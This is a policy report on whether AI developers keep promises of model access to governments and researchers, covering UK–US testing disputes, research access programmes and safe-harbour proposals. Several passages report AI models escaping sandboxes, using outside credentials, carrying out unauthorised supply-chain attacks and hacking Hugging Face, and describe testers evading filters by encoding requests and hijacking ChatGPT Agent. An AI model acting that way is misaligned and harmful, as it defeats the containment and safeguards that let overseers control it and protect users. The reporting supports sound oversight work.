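The eight companies that scored for external red-teaming were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Microsoft did not score for it, despite its overall score of 73.3%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with governments, on the basis of their memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. But a memorandum shows only that a company agreed to give access, not that it did so.

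A score of zero means that the researchers did not find enough evidence in the company's own publications. It does not prove that the company broke its promise. The researchers excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so a company would get no credit for a test that only the tester had disclosed. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government. Google scored zero for sharing information with governments, although Google DeepMind says it has worked with AISI on testing since 2023. If so, Google scored zero because it had not published enough evidence of that work.

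A zero counts more against a company on the indicators for public reporting, because the companies promised to publish that information. For 11 of the 16 companies, there was not enough public evidence that they had reported their safety evaluations. Some of the 11 may not have broken the pledge, because it covered only new models above a certain level of ability. For the companies that joined in September 2023, that meant models more powerful than their own best model at the time.

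A positive score does not prove that a company fully kept its promise. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company had also acted against the commitment, and they relied on companies' own accounts. They did reject some claims. Meta, for example, said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. The six highest scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. These companies may have behaved better, or they may just have documented their actions better.

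Researchers have since published other assessments, but none directly updates the scores on access. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed the Seoul pledge and found that most signatories had not fully kept their promises. It looked at safety frameworks, which are much easier to check than access because the companies had promised to publish them.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026 on evidence available by 3 June. One of its 37 indicators is whether independent experts had meaningful access to a model before release. A panel graded each company's risk assessment on this and five other indicators, such as internal tests and bug bounties. These grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to F for four companies. The institute grades what companies do, whether or not they promised to do it.

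The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index includes a voluntary survey, which provides details about access that companies may not publish elsewhere. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five of the eight companies graded in the previous edition took part. Five of nine took part in 2026, when xAI failed to submit answers for the first time since the index began. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

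### How much silence reveals

An outsider can conclude more from a lack of evidence when companies that keep their promises usually leave evidence of it. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 100 companies promise access to their models and 80 keep their word. Before looking for evidence, an outsider would put the chance that any one of them complied at 80%. Suppose also that 30% of kept promises leave a public record and that broken promises leave none. Then 24 companies will have a record, and the other 76 will not. Of those 76, 56 complied and 20 did not. Finding no record for a company therefore lowers the estimate that it complied to about 74%, a drop of only six percentage points.

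Now suppose that 95% of kept promises leave a record. Of the 80 companies that complied, 76 will have a record and four will not. The 20 that did not comply will have no record either, so the chance that a company without a record kept its promise is 4 in 24, or about 17%.

More generally, if *p* is the initial chance that a company complied and *r* is the share of kept promises that leave a record, the chance that it complied after no record is found is *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*]. A more suspicious outsider who starts at 50% would end at about 41% if 30% of kept promises leave a record, and at about 5% if 95% do. This formula holds only if companies never falsely claim to have complied. If half of the 20 companies that broke their promise published a misleading record, the chance that a company with no record had complied would rise from 17% to about 29%. A record would also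 no longer prove compliance, because 10 of the 86 companies with one would have broken their promise.

If companies had a duty to disclose whether they gave access, to whom and on what terms, outsiders could learn much more from a company's silence. Without such a duty, outsiders have to rely on what companies volunteer. For example, CBS News reported that the unpublished US testing framework of 2026 does not require companies to say whether they took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. A statute could impose a duty to disclose, or the promise itself could include one.

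A company can promise to publish a dated statement whenever it releases a model, saying whether it gave the promised access. Anyone can see whether the statement appeared. The duty to publish should apply even when the company has not given access, so that it has to admit the breach, publish a false statement or visibly fail to publish one. Loan contracts work similarly. In a model by Hart and John Moore, an investor cannot rely on a share of a firm's earnings because the manager can pocket them. A loan contract instead requires fixed payments and lets the investor take control if the manager misses one, so the investor does not have to prove how much the firm earned.

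### What companies can publish safely

The main objection to disclosure is that testing sometimes requires secrecy. Detailed findings could help attackers, and competitors could learn from news of a test that a new model exists. Naming a tester that holds a version of a model without safeguards might make the tester a target for hackers. These concerns are reasonable, especially since testing environments are not always secure. OpenAI has described a configuration error in one that let models reach the public internet. The Seoul commitments' exception for information that is risky to disclose or commercially sensitive reflects similar concerns.

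These are good reasons to keep findings and methods secret, and sometimes to hide a model's existence until its release, but much weaker reasons for refusing to say, once the model is public, who tested it, on what dates and with what kind of access. Companies already publish some of this. In a report included in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said that more than 100 external red-teamers had worked on GPT-4o before its launch, with access to various versions over several months. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also describes the confidentiality and publication terms for its testers.

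The Future of Life Institute's survey shows how little a company needs to reveal. Companies choose from a short list of access levels and from ranges for the longest period of continuous access. Google DeepMind answered that outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro had received a version without the filters relevant to their fields. At least two companies reported a longest period of more than two weeks. Answers like these seem unlikely to help an attacker, though they might embarrass a company that had allowed only two days.

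Disclosure at release would not cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. For these, the company could report once a year how many it had and how many of them outsiders had tested, without describing any of them. Some government tests may also be classified, in which case the company could publish their dates without naming the agency.

If the confidentiality agreement allows it, the recipient can make a company's statement that it shared a model more credible by confirming the dates and level of access. If recipients did this on a standard form for every model, they would not have to decide each time whether a complaint was worth the risk. A tester that received less than the company promised could report the actual dates on the form or decline to sign it, and outsiders would notice either.

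## Promises to governments: the British and American record

Companies rarely have to disclose who has tested their models, so the public learns whether governments got access mainly from journalists, parliamentary questions and the companies' own remarks. Four disputes between 2024 and 2026 show how much these sources can establish. They also show that outsiders cannot always tell whether a company refused access or another government interfered.

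### The dispute of April 2024

In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, AISI announced that it had begun testing advanced systems before their release. Politico reported in late April that, of the four leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-deployment access. According to people close to the matter, OpenAI and Meta had not shared the models they were about to launch, and Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without AISI having tested them. Both accounts could be true, because testing one company's models would have been enough to justify the announcement.

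Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice, and that the company was working with AISI on how to do it. Nick Clegg of Meta said companies could not go through separate procedures in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His objection is fairly consistent with the chair's statement at Bletchley, which gave governments a role in testing models developed in their own countries.

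Politico's report shows that the companies disappointed the British government, but not that they broke a promise, since no company had publicly committed at Bletchley to giving AISI a model.

Anthropic began sharing models within months. In August 2024, Clark wrote that the company had worked with AISI on a pre-deployment test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The British and American institutes then published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. These reports are better evidence of access than a company's announcement because the testers confirm that they had the models. They came out four weeks after the upgraded Claude launched and about two weeks after o1 did, so they could not have warned customers in advance.

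Meta's record is less clear. No entry in AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 names a test of an unreleased Meta model, but AISI does not publish all its tests.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. It published a short safety report about three weeks later and a longer one at the end of April. On 29 August, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter.

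Google told Time that AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, but said it had given AISI the model only after the release on 25 March. It maintained that it was honouring its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The facts are clearer here than in the 2024 dispute because Google itself confirmed when AISI got access.

It is harder to say whether Google broke a promise. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how governments take part, if they do, but there is no deadline for either. Google could argue that it met both terms late. It could also argue that an experimental launch is not a full release, and that AISI may have received the model before Google declared it stable and generally available in June. The second argument is weak, because Google opened the experimental version to its free users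 within days of launching it. Any dangerous ability would have been as available to them as it would be in a finished product.

The signatories saw this problem and asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to say who tested each model and when. Google could have ended the argument over the word "experimental" by accepting the first request, which didn't require it to share anything more.

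Google seems to have given AISI its next major model, Gemini 3, on time. A written question in Parliament in January 2026 mentioned that Google had given access to the model before deployment, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it had received, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

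The government has not kept to this rule. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, two families of Anthropic models, before their release. In September the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch. Governments naturally announce good news, so these announcements are a poor guide to how often companies withhold models.

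### The unpublished American framework

CBS News found that federal agencies completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but still had not published it in September, and that neither the government nor the companies have to say who has taken part.

Sam Altman nonetheless said that OpenAI had submitted Astra. His statement usefully identifies a company and a model, but it leaves out nearly everything an outsider would need to judge the test. He did not say how many days the government had, whether it received a version without safeguards, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The public also cannot compare OpenAI's conduct with the framework's terms.

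GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that White House officials told leading companies the government planned to review only closed models, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The report relies on people who spoke anonymously about a private meeting. If the framework's final text follows that plan, it will leave out open models, which nobody can recall after release.

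It is also unclear how free companies are to decline. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the government must now approve the partners who get restricted models through Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. This dispute was about early customers, not testing, but a company that needs officials to approve its customers would probably hesitate to refuse when the same government asks to test a model.

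Officials justify the secrecy on national security grounds. Their argument is strongest for the classified test that determines which models count. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a hostile state could learn which hacking abilities worry the United States most. The argument is much weaker for keeping secret the rules on how long a test lasts or whether participants must identify themselves.

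A coalition has called on the government to publish the framework. Senators had already made a similar request in August, about the government's restrictions on models more generally. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked for an account of the administration's policy within 30 days, including the public process and standards for deciding when a model is risky enough to restrict. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The same format would work for the testing framework, with the rules made public and the threshold in the classified annex.

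The older American promises have also changed. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a spokesperson said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing and now reflected "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anyone checking whether those two companies are keeping their promises therefore cannot assume that the wording announced in 2024 still applies.

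CAISI could in principle settle many of these questions by confirming what it received. But its staff report informally to the White House, as the Associated Press described in November, which makes it a less independent source. The White House negotiates with the same companies and may have its own reasons to present them as cooperative or uncooperative, though this does not mean that anyone has altered a test result.

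### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

The dispute of autumn 2026 began with a model from Anthropic, which had been sharing its work with AISI fairly regularly. In November 2025 AISI published findings on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) noted with approval that AISI published its results on the model's hacking ability within six days of the announcement, but warned that the British approach lacked regulatory enforcement powers.

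That weakness mattered when Anthropic released its next version in September. The company's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, describes two forms. Fable 5.1 was for general use and had strict safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, available only to vetted users. METR tested the model before release, but AISI did not.

The Financial Times broke the story. Its sources said the decision had caused concern in AISI and elsewhere in the British government, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described the decision as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release tests of its models. If Politico's account of Claude 3 in 2024 was accurate, it was not the first time, but the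 decision was clearly a break with recent practice.

The British government avoided criticising the company. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report in the House of Commons. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes Burnham as replying that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

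AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month that the institute had lacked access to the model. According to Mint, he added that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, and could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

His argument is reasonable if the purpose of testing is to follow what AI in general can do. A government that wants to know whether AI can now break into a company's network can learn this from any leading model. But the argument does not work for faults specific to one model, which can differ a lot even between close relatives. Testing Astra, for example, could not have shown how often Mythos 5.1 would reach outside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Anthropic later tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios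 inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

Parliament had difficulty getting information from AISI at about the same time. Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members were away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". His committee wanted evidence about AI and the workforce, so the delay was not directly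 connected with Mythos. However, if AISI is the main source of evidence on whether companies share their models, how readily it responds to Parliament affects how well anyone can hold those companies to account.

### The request from Washington

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies gave them to allies. The official added that the developers were American and that the government treated every new frontier model this way (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

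A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not respond. The evidence for the request therefore comes from unnamed officials in both governments.

Politico's report came two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly took it to mean that the White House had asked the companies to hold back these models too. The evidence for each model differs:

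| Model | Release | Did AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | By June 2026 | Yes | A minister's statement to the House of Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September 2026 | Yes | The Cabinet Office and de Zoete's letter |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | De Zoete's letter |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not | Press reports of the American request |
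| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes | Help Net Security's report on the launch |

Astra's testing may be consistent with the official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model, because the White House wanted to test models before the British did, not to exclude the British permanently. OpenAI said it had submitted Astra to the American government, so it could have given the model to AISI afterwards and still launched on time. This explanation is unconfirmed because no public source gives the dates of the two tests.

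### Refusal or obstruction?

According to headlines in early September, Anthropic had withheld a model. By the end of the month, it seemed more likely that the American government had prevented the company from sharing it. This matters for enforcing promises of access, because a penalty might persuade a reluctant company to share a model but would do little to sway one whose own government had ordered it not to.

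Several facts support the second explanation for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a group of American organisations and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. METR, which did test the model, is American. Like Britain, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1, though it had just begun testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

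It is still not certain that Anthropic was following a request when it left AISI out. Politico reported only that the company appeared to have agreed, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Bloomberg, it also gave AISI no explanation. If Washington had made the request, Anthropic would have had every reason to tell AISI so privately. Its silence may mean that it was not free to do so, or that it had its own reasons for leaving AISI out.

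Even if the White House did ask Anthropic and OpenAI to stop in September, by most accounts they could legally have said no. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop, but Politico and Bloomberg both described a request. In June, by contrast, the American government had issued a directive imposing export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* dates that directive to three days after the launch of Fable 5. A company under such a directive cannot lawfully supply a foreign tester.

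Refusing might have hurt the companies' business, however. The US government had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain earlier in the year, and the June restrictions showed how quickly it could close the company's foreign markets. The White House and the companies therefore probably share responsibility for the gap, because the White House created the pressure and the companies decided how far to yield to it.

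Neither company's memorandum with the British government promises AISI new models, so none of this is a proven breach of a public promise. The closest thing to a relevant promise came from the American government. In April 2024 the two countries' institutes agreed to test models jointly and, in the words of AISI's summary, to "share model access". If that agreement was still in effect in September 2026, the White House was asking companies to delay something its own institute had agreed to help with.

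In a future promise, the company could agree to tell the recipient within a few days if another government has asked it to withhold a model, or to say that it cannot explain the delay. AISI would still not have the model, but it would know whether to complain to the company or to Washington.

### The reversal, and what AISI has tested since

The request seems to have lasted only a few weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Rozen reports in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. Narayan, by then the Cabinet minister for AI, confirmed the change in a speech in London the next day.

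When a reporter asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Neither government appears to have made a binding commitment, so the White House could presumably make the same request again.

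The first good evidence that access had resumed came in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reported that AISI, METR and a tester called Frontier Design had all examined the underlying model before release. This one case does not prove that other companies have resumed giving access, and it does not show how long AISI had to examine the model or which version it received.

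AISI had also continued to work on models it already had. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that the victim gets from someone else. In October it examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack of this kind during one of its tests in July. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 had evidently not ended all cooperation between AISI and Anthropic.

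Some British politicians wanted more than a restored voluntary arrangement. On 4 September, before most of these events, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked Narayan whether the government still considered companies' voluntary commitments sufficient. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), responded to an incident in July in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Burnham has since called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his statement, asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation, which leaves the choice with them.

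### What government testing has achieved

The system has produced a good deal of useful work despite these disputes. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft that month.

CAISI's total is not a count of promises kept, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer. In July 2026, for example, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. NIST says that some of the 40 evaluations covered unreleased models, but without a list of them, outsiders cannot work out how many of CAISI's requests companies accepted.

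AISI publishes more, both about individual models and about AI in general. It found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from beginning to end. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. The length of some hacking tasks that AI could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI could hardly have measured that trend without access to a long series of models, but an industry-wide trend does not show which companies supplied theirs on time.

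When the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the July incident in its *Incident Report*, it explained that it tests for dangerous hacking abilities under deliberately permissive conditions, which include turning off some of the safety filters. Ordinary customers cannot turn those filters off, so in that test at least, AISI had more access to the model than a company sells to the public.

The strongest evidence that access makes models safer is the repairs companies made after outside tests. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with AISI and CAISI, and AISI drew attention to both. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a way of encoding harmful requests so that its filters missed them. The company then redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. These accounts are fairly credible because companies have little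 reason to invent weaknesses in their own products, though they may exaggerate how responsive they are.

OpenAI's example was ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user. CAISI found two new security flaws in it and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Early access had helped CAISI's staff understand the product's design, but they found the flaws by testing the version already on sale. A promise limited to access before release would not have covered that testing.

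## Promises to researchers

Governments usually negotiate access to AI models, whereas most academics and independent researchers have to apply for it. The access they get is often just a discount on a model anyone can buy. Researchers who try to make models misbehave also want a promise that the company will not close their accounts or sue them, and companies have been much slower to offer that.

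### How researchers get access

The simplest help a company can offer researchers is free credit for its API, which lets their software send text to a model and receive its answers. Some companies instead give away chatbot subscriptions, called seats. Both save a laboratory money, but they normally let it do only what any paying customer can.

Early access is rarer and more useful for safety work. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to test its o3 models before release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found that only some let third-party evaluators assess models before release. Everyone without early access has to rely on what companies publish, which may be shrinking. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in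 2025, although the 2025 index also used different indicators and included new companies.

Companies can also provide access through public schemes. In the United States, developers contribute credits to the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a government programme that gives researchers computing power and AI tools. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot as a way to let someone other than the developer choose who receives access.

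Finally, a company can release a model's weights, so that researchers can run it on their own machines. According to Longpre and colleagues, this made Meta's Llama models popular with outside testers, because they didn't need an account that the company could close. The licence may still restrict what researchers do. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, ended for anyone who used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

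### What the main programmes promise

The main programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer credits or seats:

| Programme | What the company offers | Who can apply | How the company decides | Acceptance numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months | Researchers in countries where OpenAI offers its API | Review every three months | None given |
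| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (OpenAI) | A year of free ChatGPT | Eligible faculty and postdoctoral researchers | Review in waves, with a waiting list | Applications only |
| External Researcher Access Program (Anthropic) | Usually $1,000 in API credits | People working on AI safety topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | Monthly review, with no reasons for rejection | None given |
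| Gemini Academic Program (Google) | API credits and higher usage limits | Faculty, staff and PhD students at academic institutions | Monthly review, at Google's discretion | None given |

In all four programmes, the company decides who gets in, so it could reject nearly everyone and still keep its word. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says that the company sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, may reject any of them for any reason, and does not reply to those it turns down. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* says that the company can also take credits away at its discretion. Google's programme was still running in June 2026, when Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduced a later version of the page. An unsuccessful applicant to any of the four programmes cannot tell whether the company accepted half of the other applicants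 or almost none.

Anthropic's programme covers only models already on sale. The company reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which it runs separately. It was once more generous to a few outside researchers. In *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, Anthropic told the British government that it had given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before the model was commercially available.

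OpenAI made a much larger and more specific promise on 29 July 2026, when it said it would give 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026)). By 10 August, OpenAI was putting new applicants on a waiting list while it reviewed more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats (University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026)). These figures cover only requested seats, so the promise is easy to check only if OpenAI publishes the number of places it has filled.

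The access offered to researchers can also change. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, grants approved after 16 November come with Plus seats, the ordinary paid subscription, while earlier awards keep their own terms. Two researchers in the same programme may therefore have different products and usage limits. OpenAI may also study how participants use ChatGPT.

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic and the NAIRR pilot. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access lasted. Seven reported no measure of whether recipients had used their award or what they had achieved with it. Two separate AI-assisted readings of the programmes' public terms produced these same counts, so the findings are fairly reliable. The readings differed on how many programmes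 did not state who was liable for misuse, with one counting five and the other seven.

An award can also go unused for reasons outside the company's control. Lavinda had won a workspace with 25 seats at an American university whose policy required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked, received an automated ticket, and had no substantive reply 18 days later. This is a single first-hand account, but it shows how a count of seats awarded can overstate how much research a programme supports. The provider could report 25 seats while the group's project was still waiting for permission. Lavinda suggests that companies publish the share of awards that recipients use, how long recipients take to start, and whether they are still active after, for example, 90 days.

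### What the terms forbid

Credits do not exempt researchers from a company's ordinary rules. Unlike a historian who uses Claude to transcribe letters, someone studying jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) has to do what those rules prohibit.

Anthropic tells applicants that its enforcement team will act against their accounts in the usual way if they break the usage policy too often. Researchers who specialise in jailbreaks can instead apply to its bug bounty programme, and those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. The second option favours researchers with contacts at the company. Two years earlier, Longpre and colleagues had recorded a related complaint that knowing employees across the industry, and at OpenAI in particular, seemed to improve a researcher's chances of access.

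OpenAI also requires recipients of credits to follow its usage policies, although the topics it wants to fund include red-teaming and the misuse of models. Researchers who believe the company suspended their account by mistake can appeal through its help centre. The Gemini programme page lists safety evaluation among the programme's interests but does not mention exemptions.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which these rules led OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney to suspend people doing public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had good reasons. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, later a co-author of the paper, while he was investigating whether its system reproduced copyrighted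 images. Its terms of service warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

It is harder to tell how much research never happened because people feared losing their accounts. The paper's evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who had gone ahead anyway, so it leaves out the people most likely to have been deterred, as the paper acknowledges.

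### A safe harbour for good-faith research

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to anyone who tests their public models in good faith. Such a promise is called a safe harbour because it protects people who follow certain rules from penalties. The idea has precedents in computer security, where many companies promise not to sue hackers who report weaknesses responsibly. Campaigners had also proposed a safe harbour for social media researchers, who clearly needed one. In August 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform.

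The first promise is that a company would not threaten or bring legal action against researchers who followed its policy on reporting flaws. It would treat their work as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and give up claims under copyright law that they had bypassed its technical protections. It would also waive any of its terms that prohibited the research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

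The second promise is technical and concerns researchers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers, would not use its own interests as a reason to restrict research, and would reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It would also offer a transparent appeals process and an access programme with independent review of proposals.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

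The promise not to sue would be the easier of the two to check, because it is clear and a researcher who received a legal threat would know at once that the company had broken it. "All reasonable efforts" is closer to the vague wording of other access promises, and an automated filter could close an account without anyone at the company having decided to. The promise of an appeal and reinstatement partly makes up for this by committing the company to a specific response.

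Longpre and colleagues would base protection on what a person did, judged afterwards, so that criminals could not get it just by claiming to be researchers. Someone who stole data or published a dangerous method without warning would have no protection. Judging afterwards works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, since a company has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious user long before a court could examine the user's motives. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, NAIRR or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance. Each body would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already acted as a go-between for researchers using Meta's social media data.

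Companies would also have to stop being the sole judges of good faith. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for conventional security research, but kept "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. A promise offers researchers very little if the company can decide afterwards that they acted in bad faith. Even a well-drafted promise would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, because only governments can rule that out. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but this did not clearly extend to people who make a model produce hateful or abusive material.

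OpenAI came closest to adopting the proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper found it unclear what these phrases covered. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer with comprehensive protections for outside evaluators. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress had also declined to grant an exemption from American copyright law for research into bias and similar faults in generative AI.

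Progress since then has come mainly from the security industry. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop reported that the framework was meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and to cover AI safety as well as security. A standard text is easier for companies to adopt, but it protects researchers only when they study the systems of companies that have adopted it. Also in January, Brundage and colleagues still recommended safe harbours and pointed out that developers could create them by contract without waiting for legislation. In March, Anthropic refused to exempt researchers from its usage policy. As of late 2026, no major developer appears to have adopted both halves of the 2024 proposal.

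### Promises to release a model

A promise to publish a model is much easier to check than a promise to help researchers. On the due date, anyone can try to download the files, so the check doesn't depend on the company reporting its own compliance or on researchers risking their access by complaining.

Google DeepMind made such a promise under pressure. On 8 May 2024, the company and its sister firm Isomorphic Labs published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. The paper described the method but came without working code. Scientists could use the system only through a website that limited their daily predictions, and hundreds signed a letter of protest. In mid-May, Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said the company would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

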